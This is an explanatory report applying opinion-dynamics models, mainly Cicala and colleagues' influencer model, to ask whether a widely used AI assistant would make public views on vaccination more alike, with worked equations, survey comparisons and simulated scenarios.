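# Would One Widely Used AI Assistant Make Public Views on Vaccination More Alike? What Influencer Models of Opinion Predict

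## What the question asks and the ideas behind it

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how opinions form and change in a population. Its models include ordinary people and often a few more influential sources, such as newspapers, political parties and health authorities. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which are general-purpose chatbots built on large language models, are a recent addition to those sources. They are unusual because a single product answers an enormous number of people. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, although duplicate accounts and devices may inflate the count, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Many of these people ask about their health. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a 2026 analysis of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of American volunteers, found that health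 and medicine was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten.

This report asks whether people's views on vaccines would become more alike if hundreds of millions of them asked the same AI assistant about vaccines. Models in which a few prominent voices pull other people's opinions toward their own predict that they would, if the assistant stays close to the medical consensus and the population already leans toward it. Real assistants only partly satisfy the assumptions behind that prediction, so the evidence supports a modest narrowing of views at most.

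An opinion model is a set of rules for how opinions change, precise enough to calculate where those opinions end up. The modeller first has to turn an opinion into a number. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, describe opinions as people's "cognitive orientations" towards an issue, event or person, and then treat them as quantities. For vaccination, Cicala, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Model of Opinion Dynamics with Application to Vaccine Denial*, use a scale, written x, on which 0 is neutral, +1 is the position of medical experts and −1 is that of vaccine deniers. A parent who accepts most childhood vaccines but delays some might have an opinion of 0.4.

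Representing a person's view as a single number, x, blurs together belief, attitude and behaviour. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) note in *Models of Social Influence* that the "opinion" in such models can stand for any of the three. With vaccines, these often differ. Someone can believe that the flu jab is safe, feel vaguely uneasy about it and never get round to booking one.

A source is an influencer, institution or assistant whose stated position attracts people's opinions. In many of these models, if the sources stop changing, the distribution of opinions across the population settles into a stable form, called the equilibrium distribution. Individuals' opinions may still change after that, while the overall distribution stays the same. The spread is the standard deviation of opinion across the population, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the average opinion.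 Homogenising opinion means reducing the spread, whichever way the average moves.

### More alike, more favourable, more accurate

People often confuse three outcomes: opinions becoming more alike, the average opinion moving, and beliefs becoming more accurate. None of these guarantees either of the others. An example with five imaginary people shows this.

| What happens | The five opinions afterwards | Average | Spread |
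|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Everyone moves up by 0.2 | −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 0 | −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Everyone moves halfway to +1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Everyone moves halfway to −1 | −0.9, −0.7, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.28 |
| Only the two most favourable people move halfway to +1 | −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

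If everyone's opinion moves up by 0.2, the average rises but the spread doesn't change. Moving everyone halfway to neutral halves the spread, and leaves the average unchanged if it was already neutral. So a trial that reports only an average gain in vaccine confidence doesn't show whether the participants came to agree more with one another.

Judging accuracy requires a standard from outside the group. Where the medical evidence firmly supports the experts, closeness to +1 on this scale is a fair stand-in for accuracy. The five people's views become equally alike whether everyone moves halfway to +1 or halfway to −1, but only the move toward +1 brings them nearer to the evidence.

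The bottom row of the table shows how a popular assistant can make views less alike. Two people move towards the experts and nobody moves away, so the average rises a little, but the spread grows because those two were already at the favourable end. The effect on the spread therefore depends on who listens to the assistant as well as on what it says.

### From averaging to influencers

The oldest idea in the field is that people average their opinions with those of others. The psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a more general one in 1974. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's opinions, using weights that add up to one. Proskurnikov and Tempo work through an example with three people in a row. The middle person weighs all three opinions equally, while each outer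 person gives equal weight to their own opinion and the middle person's. If their opinions start at −1, +1 and +1, they are 0, 1/3 and 1 after one round, and in the long run all three approach 3/7, or about 0.43. The middle person's starting opinion has a weight of three sevenths in that result and each outer person's has two sevenths, so a better-connected person has more influence on the group's final opinion.

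This kind of averaging always produces consensus, with the spread of opinions falling to zero, if everyone gives some weight to their own opinion and at least one person's view reaches everybody else, directly or through a chain of others. This result was a problem for the model because real communities stay divided on many issues. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get two lasting camps out of such a model. In their review, Flache and colleagues interpret much of the later literature as a series of answers to that question.

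One answer is that some people never change their minds. If only one person is stubborn and everyone hears that person, directly or indirectly, the whole group eventually adopts that person's position, but two stubborn people who disagree make consensus impossible. For example, a woman who gives equal weight to her own view, to an expert fixed at +1 and to a denier fixed at −1 ends at 0, wherever she starts.

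Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a milder version, in which people average others' opinions but stay partly attached to their own initial one. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), reproduce an example with four people whose opinions on a numerical scale start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The standard deviation drops from about 28 to 7.5. With the same weights but no attachment to initial opinions, all four would have ended at 75, the opinion of the one completely stubborn member. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported this model, while most related models lack such support.

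Stubborn agents can also represent organisations. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) model ordinary people who meet at random and adjust their opinions to one another, along with a few agents, standing for leaders, parties or media, who never change theirs. If the stubborn agents disagree, the ordinary people never reach consensus, and their views fluctuate indefinitely. If an assistant that everybody consulted were the only stubborn agent, it would eventually bring everyone to its position. But medical societies and anti-vaccine campaigners already hold opposing positions on vaccination, and neither group is likely to give way.

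Bounded confidence, a rule under which people ignore opinions too far from their own, is a different answer to Abelson. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, credits the idea to two groups working independently. In the model Deffuant, Neau and colleagues present in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), random pairs of people meet, and their opinions move closer only if they differ by less than a threshold. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, each person averages the opinions of everyone within the threshold at once. In both versions, a large threshold leads to agreement and a small one leads to separate clusters that no longer affect each other.

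Hegselmann and Krause ran their version with 625 random opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.01 left 38 distinct opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced a consensus. The vaccination scale from −1 to +1 is twice as long, so the corresponding thresholds are 0.02, 0.3 and 0.5.

The word "alike" needs a precise definition because, when opinions form clusters, a population can lose most of its variety of opinion and stay about as divided as before. Suppose four people hold opinions of −0.9, −0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, and each ignores anyone whose opinion is more than 0.5 away. After one round of averaging, their opinions are −0.8, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Four distinct opinions have become two, but the spread has fallen only from 0.81 to 0.80, so by the definition above almost no homogenising has taken place.

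Influencer models focus on prominent sources and give ordinary conversation a small role or none. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe a forerunner, Taylor's model, in which people are influenced both by one another and by fixed "communication sources" such as the mass media. If every person is influenced by at least one source, directly or through other people, final opinions do not depend on initial ones. They depend on the sources' positions and on who listens to whom and how closely. If an assistant behaves like such a source, the list of sources is a better guide to the public's eventual opinions than what people think today.

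*Modelling opinion dynamics under the impact of influencer and media strategies* (Helfmann, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, 2023) presents a more recent and more complex model. Peers, media outlets and social media influencers all pull a person's opinion towards their own, and the outlets and influencers slowly drift towards their followers' opinions. With suitable settings, the peer part of the model becomes DeGroot's averaging or bounded confidence.

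Cicala and colleagues, by contrast, leave peers out of their model. Opinion depends on a few major sources, a mild general tendency towards moderation, and random drift, and a source's influence fades smoothly with distance instead of stopping at a threshold. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether an influencer persuades someone directly or through a friend who got the opinion from that influencer. That seems right if the friend only passes the message on, but it is less convincing if the friend argues back.

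This is the natural model for asking about an assistant, since an assistant fits into it as one more source. Such a model is useful for working out which circumstances would bring opinions closer together and which would not, but it is not a forecasting tool. Cicala and colleagues had almost no data for their parameters, acknowledge that they had to guess them, and expect only the qualitative features of their results to hold up. Flache and colleagues found a similar problem across the field, which has plenty of theory but few empirical tests.

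### What an assistant would have to be like

For an assistant to act as a single influencer in this sense, four things have to be true of it.

The assistant must hold one position. In practice, "the assistant" is several competing products, whose makers revise them every few months. These products add up to one strong source if they all put vaccines at about the same point on the scale. But if one leaned towards the experts and another towards the sceptics, they would be two sources in disagreement, which is a well-known way to keep a population divided.

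It must also give everyone the same answer, which a television broadcast does automatically, unlike a chatbot. If an assistant's answers fell halfway between the experts' position and each user's existing view, a user at 0.8 would get an answer at 0.9, and a user at −0.8 would get one at 0.1. Both answers would still pull users upwards, but only half as far as the experts' position would. An assistant that agreed with its users completely would not pull them at all. Some variation between users is proper, since the right advice on a live vaccine is different for a patient with a weakened immune system. Such variation may increase, as the service described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) connects to a user's own health data and apps.

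The assistant's influence also has to last. A source in the model influences people continuously, whereas a real person may ask about vaccines once, before a child's appointment, and not again for a year. If the effect of that conversation wears off within weeks, other sources again become the main influence on the person's views, and the assistant counts as a weak source however persuasive it was that day.

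Finally, many people must use and trust the assistant, including people who doubt vaccines. If it mostly persuades people who already favour vaccination, both the average and the spread increase, as in the bottom row of the table. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but that figure leaves out anyone who distrusts chatbots too much to try one. If such people are also more likely to distrust vaccines, the assistant will miss the group whose views would have to move for the spread to shrink.

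## How opinion moves when prominent sources attract it

To build their model, Cicala and colleagues first write a rule for how one person's opinion moves, then turn it into an equation for the whole population. The rule shows where people's opinions are heading, and the equation shows how many people end up there and how widely their views differ.

### One person's opinion

The experts, the deniers and the general tendency toward moderation each pull on a person with opinion x. The model adds up the three pulls:

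g(x) = −ax + Σ bⱼ · k(xⱼ − x) · (xⱼ − x)

Here g(x) is how fast the opinion changes, and a is how strongly it tends toward moderation. The sum runs over the sources, each with a position xⱼ and a strength bⱼ. A source's pull is its strength, times the gap between its position and the person's, times a factor k that shrinks as the gap grows.

Moderation is a "global attractor", meaning it pulls on opinions at any distance. Its pull is proportional to a person's distance from neutral, so it affects extremists most. The model needs at least one force of this kind because otherwise random drift would carry some opinions outward forever and the population would never settle.

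Sources are "local attractors", whose pull fades to nothing for people whose views are far away. No data exist on how influence declines with distance, so Cicala and colleagues assume a Gaussian shape, the familiar bell curve:

k(h) = (1/σ²) exp(−h²/σ²)

In this formula, h is the gap and σ is the source's width of influence. The pull is zero for someone who already agrees with the source, peaks at a gap of about 0.7σ, and falls to less than a tenth of its maximum by 2σ. Because of the factor 1/σ², the pull added up over all gaps equals the strength b whatever the width, so a narrower source pulls harder over a smaller range of opinions.

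For vaccination, the default settings put the experts at +1 with a strength of 1 and a width of 1, and the deniers at −1 with a strength of 0.7 and a width of 0.5. Moderation has a strength of 0.1. The table applies the formula to six people with different opinions. Positive numbers are pulls towards the experts' end.

| Opinion now | Moderation | Experts | Deniers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
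| −0.95 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.14 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.52 | −0.31 |
| −0.3 | 0.03 | 0.24 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

A neutral person moves towards the experts, because only the experts' influence is wide enough to reach the middle of the scale. Someone at −0.5 moves towards the deniers. The dividing line is at about −0.30. People below it move towards a resting point at −0.95, and people above it move towards one at 0.91. Both resting points are slightly closer to neutral than the sources are, mainly because of the pull of moderation.

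In this model, nobody's opinion moves away from a source. Cicala and colleagues accept that some people react against messages far from their own view, but assume the reaction is weak. If it were strong, public health campaigns could make committed deniers more extreme, which this model cannot represent.

### From one person to a population

Under the rule for individuals alone, everyone would end up at one of two points. Real opinions also shift for reasons unrelated to prominent sources, such as a bad reaction to a vaccine or a friend's illness. The model represents these other influences as random drift of size D, which is also 0.1 by default.

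Let u(x, t) be the density of opinion at time t, so that the area under the curve between two opinions is the share of people whose views lie between them. The density changes as follows:

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² − ∂(g·u)/∂x

The last term moves people along the scale at the speed g set by the individual rule. The term with D spreads them from crowded opinions to less crowded ones nearby. Nobody enters or leaves the population. Physicists call this a Fokker–Planck equation and use it for particles that a steady force pushes in one direction while random collisions jostle them.

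At equilibrium the two flows cancel at every point on the scale, which requires D·u′ = g·u, where u′ is the slope of the density. The density therefore rises wherever individuals tend to move up the scale and falls wherever they tend to move down, so it peaks at the resting points. The solution is proportional to exp(G), where G is the integral of g divided by D. With a Gaussian pull, one can work out the integral exactly:

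G(x) = −ax²/(2D) + Σ (bⱼ/(2D)) exp(−(x − xⱼ)²/σⱼ²)

The first part comes from moderation, and each term in the sum comes from one source. The density is exp(G) divided by the total area under it, which makes the shares add up to 100%.

More complex models often lack an exact formula of this kind. In *Kinetic compartmental models driven by opinion dynamics* (2023), for example, people respond to opinion leaders, to one another and to an epidemic, and an explicit equilibrium is hard to obtain.

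Turned upside down, G can be pictured as a landscape in which moderation forms a wide, shallow bowl and each source adds a well. The source's strength sets the well's depth, and its width of influence sets how far the well extends. People roll downhill like marbles, while random drift shakes the landscape and occasionally moves one from one well to another. Deeper or wider wells collect more marbles. Because depth appears inside an exponential, small differences in strength have large effects on how many people gather around each source. With D at 0.1, adding 0.2 to a source's strength makes its position about 2.7 times as crowded relative to positions beyond its reach.

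Cicala and colleagues prove that every population ends up with this distribution, wherever its opinions started. There can be only one equilibrium, because the equation D·u′ = g·u has only one solution whose shares add up to 100%. To show that the population approaches it, they write the difference between the current distribution and the equilibrium as a sum of fixed shapes, each shrinking or growing at its own constant rate. Standard results from Sturm–Liouville theory show that such shapes can make up any starting distribution, that their decay rates form an increasing sequence, and that only the first shape never crosses zero. The equilibrium density is positive everywhere, so it must be the first shape, and its rate is zero because it does not change. All the other rates are therefore positive, so the differences die away.

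This result applies to the whole population. An individual's opinion still has two resting points, and two similar people can stay near different ones for a long time.

### The default case

With the default settings, the formula gives one peak at 0.91, on the experts' side, and another at −0.95, on the deniers' side. About 16% of people are below zero, the average opinion is 0.62 and the spread is 0.72. We calculated these figures from the formula because the paper does not report them. The experts' peak is about four times as high as the deniers' peak and 24 times as high as the lowest point between them. Only about 13% of people are within 0.5 of neutral.

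The model's 16% is close to the real figure because Cicala and colleagues tuned the model to match it. They set the deniers' strength to 0.7 to fit a 2023 survey in which, they say, about 18% of Americans believed vaccines to be unsafe. But the release they cite, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Vaccine Confidence Falls as Belief in Health Misinformation Grows*, puts that share at 16%, with 71% considering vaccines safe. Matching either number is not evidence that the model is right, because any model with an adjustable strength could do it. A single scale for "vaccination" also hides large differences between vaccines. In the same survey, only 9% of respondents thought the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine unsafe, compared with 24% for the Covid-19 vaccine.

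The other parameters are supported by even less evidence, and some make a large difference. If random drift is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the share below zero rises from 16% to about 30% and the spread from 0.72 to about 1.0. There are still two peaks, but how much any new source would narrow the spread depends heavily on the amount of drift, which nobody has measured.

### When the government turns neutral

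The paper's second case represents a country where the health authorities no longer agree with the medical profession. The experts split into two sources. Professional bodies stay at +1 with a strength of 0.7, the government moves to 0 with a strength of 0.3, and both have a width of 1. The deniers do not change. Together, the two medical sources are as strong as the experts were, so the change in the outcome comes from their disagreement.

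Cicala and colleagues report that the positive resting point falls from 0.91 to 0.64, while the negative one barely moves, from −0.95 to −0.92. Solving the equation with their printed parameters gives a positive value closer to 0.69, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. People who trust medical experts settle on a compromise between the two official positions.

The shares change more than the resting points do. The paper also varies the government's position across the whole scale, and we again used the formula to calculate summary figures for three of those positions.

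| Government's position | Average opinion | Spread | Share below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, with the experts | 0.62 | 0.72 | 16% |
| 0, neutral | 0.15 | 0.80 | 38% |
| −1, with the deniers | −0.39 | 0.86 | 70% |

A neutral government makes people's views less alike, even though neutral is the middle of the scale. It draws some people into the gap between the two sides, but it also weakens the experts' pull, and more people end up with the deniers. A well-known source that says "do your own research" can therefore increase disagreement, and the same may be true of any new source that tries to be balanced.

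A hostile government lowers the opinion of committed supporters of vaccination less than a neutral one does. If the government moves all the way to −1, the positive resting point climbs back to about 0.85, because the government's position is by then too far from the supporters' views to influence them much. A hostile government still does more damage overall, because it wins over people nearer the middle.

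In the paper's simulation, which starts from the default population and then splits the experts, the positive peak soon shifts down the scale, but the negative peak grows much later. People adjust quickly within a well but need a run of random drift to move to another. Someone near the positive resting point returns to it at a rate of about 0.6. The slowest decay rate in the stability proof, which explains the delay, is only about 0.093, so the remaining difference from equilibrium halves roughly every 7.5 units of time.

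Nobody knows how long a unit of time in the model is. It might be a month or five years, so the model can predict the order of events but not their dates.

### Comparing the conflict case with events

The United States has since provided something close to a test. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reports in its *Midterm Election Update* (2026) that federal policy has moved towards fewer routine childhood vaccinations, more individual choice and greater scepticism about the safety of some vaccines. KFF (2026) also noted in its autumn poll that a presidential order that season called for splitting the combined MMR vaccine into three separate ones. A position of 0 for the government now looks too favourable to vaccination.

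The guess about relative strength has held up better. *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance from AMA than CDC* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that asked Americans whose advice on vaccine safety they would be more likely to accept if the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, disagreed. The AMA was chosen by 35% and the CDC by 16%. Among people who picked one of the two, the split was 69 to 31, almost exactly the model's 0.7 to 0.3. However, about half of the public picked neither, and the number of people who prefer a source does not measure how strongly that source attracts opinion.

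Opinion has changed less than the model's long-run figures suggest. The clearest decline is in strong support. *One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 adults by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that the share calling childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63% in 2025 to 57% in 2026. The model predicts this kind of early decline among supporters. But the share was 54% in 2019 and 70% in 2022, so it was already falling before the government changed course and may simply be returning to its pre-pandemic level.

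Other measures changed little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Study Finds Declining Perception of Safety of Covid-19, Flu, and MMR Vaccines* describes a small decline in support, yet 83% of adults still considered the MMR vaccine safe in late 2025, compared with 81% in the centre's October 2023 survey. In November 2026, Gallup found that the perceived importance of childhood vaccines had risen slightly but remained below the level of earlier decades, particularly among Republicans (Brenan, 2026, *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up*).

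The model has no unit of time, so it is compatible with almost any delay. This is a weakness, but it means the evidence so far does not refute the model. That evidence fits a slow response to the government's change of position about as well as it fits the government having little influence on these opinions.

### Is the middle really empty?

The shape of the distribution is easier to check, because the model predicts two camps with few people in between. When KFF (2026) asked 2,480 American adults in May 2026 about the false claim that MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children", the answers did not look like two camps.

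| Answer | June 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | 3% | 4% |
| Probably true | 20% | 22% |
| Probably false | 43% | 39% |
| Definitely false | 32% | 33% |

Six in ten people chose one of the two "probably" answers, a group that KFF calls the "malleable middle". Almost no one is at the deniers' end. The distribution has barely changed in three years, which is consistent with opinion being near an equilibrium, but also with few people ever changing their minds.

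A defender of the model can reply that the survey question measures how sure people are about one factual claim, whereas x measures where they stand on vaccination, so an uncertain answer need not indicate a middle position. Someone can have every childhood vaccine on schedule, feel strongly in favour, and still answer "probably false" because they don't feel qualified to be certain about the science. There is some support for this reply in the same poll, where 53% of adults were "very confident" that the MMR vaccine is safe for children, but only 33% called the autism claim definitely false. At least a fifth of adults were therefore very confident in the vaccine's safety but did not call the claim definitely false.

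The reply does not account for everyone. KFF (2026) also sorted people by their answers to four false claims, which concerned autism, the dangers of the measles vaccine, deaths from Covid-19 vaccines, and whether mRNA vaccines change a person's DNA. Of the adults surveyed, 29% firmly rejected the claims and another 26% rejected all four with less certainty. Only 1% consistently believed the claims, and 6% leaned towards believing all four. Another 31% gave a mixture of true and false answers and were unsure about at least half of the claims. These people do not appear to be hiding a firm view behind cautious wording. Mixed beliefs were also common among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines, 45% of whom were in this group.

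A parent can also hold an intermediate view with complete conviction. About half of parents in KFF's autumn 2026 poll mistakenly believed that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children, a position between following the experts' schedule and refusing vaccines outright.

So the model is probably wrong about the middle of the opinion range, though a fair test would need a survey that measured position and certainty separately. One possible cause is that it treats contrarian influencers as a source that draws people towards −1. Drew Altman, the president of KFF, suggests that influencers, officials and the media may mostly spread confusion and uncertainty. In the model, that effect would be closer to more random drift, or a source nearer neutral, than to a deep well at the far end. This matters for an assistant because clearing up confusion is a different task from changing a committed denier's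 mind.

### Adding conversation between people

Cicala and colleagues leave conversation out of their model, and results from a model with both conversation and prominent sources suggest that this omission matters. Haensch, Dragovic and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion Dynamics Related to Covid-19 Vaccine Hesitancy and Mega-Influencers*, simulated 1,000 people whose opinions ran from 0, for no hesitancy, to 2, for strong hesitancy. In each round, people averaged their own opinion with those of the people who influenced them, typically seven to nine others, mostly living nearby. They ignored anyone whose opinion was 1.5 or more away from their own, a form of bounded confidence.

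One set of runs began with estimates for Montgomery County, Alabama, in mid-2021, where 79% of people were willing to have the vaccine, 10% were hesitant or unsure and 11% were strongly hesitant. When the simulated residents influenced only each other, they reached a tight consensus in favour of vaccination. Haensch and colleagues then added a "mega-influencer", such as a governor or a broadcaster, with a fixed opinion of 2. It could reach 80% of people, but only while their opinions were within 1.5 of its own. The consensus moved to hesitancy, even though each listener gave the mega-influencer no more weight than a single friend.

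This happened even though the 79% who accepted the vaccine began outside the mega-influencer's range. Unsure people connected the two, because they listened to both the mega-influencer and their accepting friends. Once those friends' opinions rose above 0.5, the mega-influencer could influence them directly. A source can therefore affect people who don't listen to it. In the model of Cicala and colleagues, one could imitate this by increasing the source's width, but the right increase would depend on who talks to whom.

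A second mega-influencer, this time in favour of vaccination, could reverse the shift in average opinion without matching its opponent's reach. When it reached 60% of people, the average fell back to about 0.25 on the hesitancy scale. But views always varied much more with two opposed mega-influencers than with none. *A geospatial bounded confidence model including mega-influencers* (2022) applies a related model to national views on Covid-19 vaccines and shows the same weakening of local consensus.

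The two models differ in what happens without prominent sources. In Haensch and colleagues' model, opinions converge because conversation draws people towards the average. In Cicala and colleagues' default case, removing both sources leaves only moderation and random drift, and opinions form a bell curve around neutral with a spread of 1.0. Adding the experts and deniers reduces the spread to 0.72. Opposed sources therefore widen the range of views in the first model and narrow it in the second, because only in the first would conversation have kept people together anyway. Cicala and colleagues' default case may exaggerate how much prominent sources unify opinion, since it leaves out the pull of conversation.

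### Sources that move and followers who leave

In both of these models the sources keep their positions whatever the public thinks of them. In the model of Helfmann and colleagues, media outlets and influencers drift towards their followers, and people can change which influencer they follow. They are more likely to switch to one with similar opinions, and to one whose followers use the same media outlet as they do. In one run with 250 people, two outlets and four influencers, four clusters formed around the influencers, split into about eight, and then regrouped into two near the media outlets. The simulations concern the early stages of a debate, and the two clusters would also merge if the run continued for much longer.

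Helfmann and colleagues used the model to study how an influencer might gain followers. They introduced a new influencer at a neutral position with no followers and moved it steadily towards an extreme. It attracted people along the way and finished with 18% of the population. They then added a rival and calculated its best response, which was to move alongside the newcomer and take its followers rather than argue from the opposite side. This cut the newcomer's final share to 4%. These numbers depend on the chosen settings, but they show that an influencer can gain an audience by moving away from the centre, a motive that fixed sources cannot have.

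The CDC's recent history shows that audiences respond when a source changes position. The share of Americans who trust its health recommendations fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later, according to the Harvard and de Beaumont poll. PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026) notes that Republican voters were the only group whose trust rose, from 63% to 67%. In the conflict case, by contrast, the government keeps its strength of 0.3 whatever position it takes. If a government loses strength as it moves away from the experts, it will draw fewer people towards neutral than the model predicts, but the experts will still have lost an ally. An assistant whose makers changed its position on vaccines could lose influence in the same way.

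## What the model predicts when one assistant is added

We added the assistant to the model as one more source, with its own position, strength and width of influence. We gave it a strength of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the medical experts and 0.7 for the deniers. Nobody has measured how strongly an assistant attracts opinion, so this value is only an illustration. We also assumed that everyone uses the assistant and gets the same answer. We kept all other settings from the default case.

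We calculated the figures below from Cicala and colleagues' formula for the equilibrium distribution, but they did not model an assistant themselves. The figures therefore describe where opinion would eventually settle if the sources never changed.

| Case | Share below 0 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 16% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Assistant at +1, width 1 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Assistant at +1, width 0.5 | 3% | 0.91 | 0.36 |
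| Neutral assistant at 0, width 1 | 17% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Assistant at −1, width 0.5 | 59% | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Two rivals, at +1 (width 1) and −1 (width 0.5), each with strength 0.25 | 14% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

An assistant that agrees with the experts roughly halves the spread of opinions and leaves very few people on the deniers' side. Its width has little effect, because a narrower source pulls harder on fewer people and the two effects nearly cancel. Cicala and colleagues found a similar result when they varied the professional bodies' influence. Strength had a large effect on the share of people with favourable opinions and width had a small one, with support highest at a medium width.

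### When an assistant makes opinion less alike

Most of the spread in the default case comes from the distance between the two camps. If p is the share of people in the deniers' camp and d is the distance between the average opinions of the two camps, then:

spread² = average variance within the camps + p(1 − p)d²

In the default case p is about 0.14 and d about 1.8, and the second term makes up three quarters of the total. (The deniers' camp ends at the dividing line of −0.30, so it is slightly smaller than the group of people below zero.) Because p(1 − p) is largest when the camps are equal in size, the spread narrows if a minority camp shrinks and widens if it grows, up to the point where the camps are equal.

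This explains the result for the assistant at −1. With a strength of 0.5, it makes the two camps nearly equal in size, and the spread rises to 0.94. With a strength of 1, it would put 93% of people below zero and cut the spread to 0.49, so it would make opinions more alike, but at the wrong end of the scale.

An accurate assistant can also divide a public that leans the other way. In the earlier case of a hostile government, 70% of people end up below zero and the spread is 0.86. Adding an assistant at +1 with a strength of 0.25 reduces that share to 45% but raises the spread to 0.93. At a strength of 0.5, the share falls to just under a quarter and the spread to 0.80. The model therefore predicts that an assistant makes views more alike only if most people are already on its side or it is strong enough to win over a majority.

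### The neutral assistant

A neutral assistant narrows the spread of views from 0.72 to 0.59, partly because support for vaccination weakens. The people who move are mostly supporters. The share of people above 0.5 falls from 73% to 58%, and the share within 0.5 of neutral rises from 13% to 32%. The peak on the experts' side falls from 0.91 to 0.69, while the share of people below zero stays almost the same.

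Adding a neutral source with the government's strength of 0.3 narrows the spread to 0.65, whereas the government's move to neutral in the conflict case widened it to 0.80. The results differ because the government had been on the experts' side, so the experts lost an ally when it moved. The assistant is new, so the experts keep all of their strength.

A real assistant might do some of both, because people who ask a chatbot may stop asking their doctor. If an assistant at +1 took over half of the experts' strength, nothing would change, since the total pull towards +1 would be the same. If a neutral assistant took over that half instead, 53% of people would end up below zero. The spread would be 0.73, almost the same as without an assistant, so the spread alone would not reveal the drop in support.

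Cicala and colleagues left neutral influencers out of their model because they "do not focus attention on that neutrality". That is reasonable for people who post videos, since they would rarely make one about having no opinion. But an assistant has to answer when a parent asks whether a vaccine is safe, and an answer that gives both sides equal weight shows the parent a neutral position.

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, found a similar pull towards the middle in a very different simulation, where language models played the people as well as the assistant. The simulation covered 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Each simulated person rated a statement on a five-point scale, heard from a contact and in most cases from the assistant, and then rated it again, over several rounds. An assistant told to be neutral changed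 the final average rating by 0.12 points in groups of similar people and 0.07 points in mixed groups. Grisold and Schneider argue that similar people push one another towards the extremes, and that the neutral assistant interrupts this.

These shifts are small, and simulated people may not respond as real ones do. Grisold and Schneider nevertheless suggest that regulators might counteract extremist views by requiring companies to instruct their models to be neutral. Neutrality might suit a question of values, such as whether parents should be allowed to modify their children's genes, one of the 50 statements. But on the safety of a well-tested vaccine, judging by the influencer model, the same instruction would mainly reduce the number of people who firmly support vaccination.

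### How an assistant can empty a camp it barely reaches

The assistant at +1 has almost no direct effect on committed deniers. With a width of 1, its pull on someone at −1 is about 0.018, while the deniers' pull on people near them reaches 0.60. With a width of 0.5, the assistant's pull at −1 is less than a millionth. The deniers' camp still nearly disappears at both widths.

Random drift moves people out of the anti-vaccine side. Suppose a man firmly opposes vaccines, and then his niece falls badly ill with measles and a nurse he likes patiently answers his questions. A run of such events can carry his opinion past the dividing line, and from there the experts draw him towards +1. Some people also drift the other way, and without an assistant the two flows balance when 16% of the population is below zero. An assistant at +1 strengthens the pull on the experts' side, so people who arrive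 there are much less likely to leave.

To separate the two effects, we calculated the average time, in the model's units, that a person takes to move from one end of the scale to the other.

| Case | From −1 to +1 | From +1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 27 | 150 |
| Assistant at +1, width 1 | 17 | 850 |
| Assistant at +1, width 0.5 | 24 | 1,000 |

The narrow assistant barely speeds up departures from the deniers' camp, but people who leave take almost seven times as long to return. The wide assistant also helps people leave, because it can reach those already near the dividing line, and it moves that line from −0.30 to −0.36.

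Physicists call this the Kramers problem, after Hendrik Kramers, who worked out how often a jostled particle escapes from a well. *Overcoming Barriers* (2025) explains that the rate depends mainly on the height of the barrier and the intensity of the noise. The delay in the conflict case is typical of such systems. *Large fluctuations in multi-attractor systems and the generalized Kramers problem* reports that a balance between wells takes exponentially longer to form than a balance within one.

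Within one or two units of time after the assistant is added, supporters of vaccination gather more tightly around the experts' position. If nobody has changed camps by then, the spread has fallen only from 0.72 to about 0.70. Nearly all of the predicted narrowing, from 0.70 to 0.38, happens only as people cross from one camp to the other. We estimate that the remaining distance to equilibrium halves about every ten units, so about 9% of people would still hold opinions below zero after ten units.

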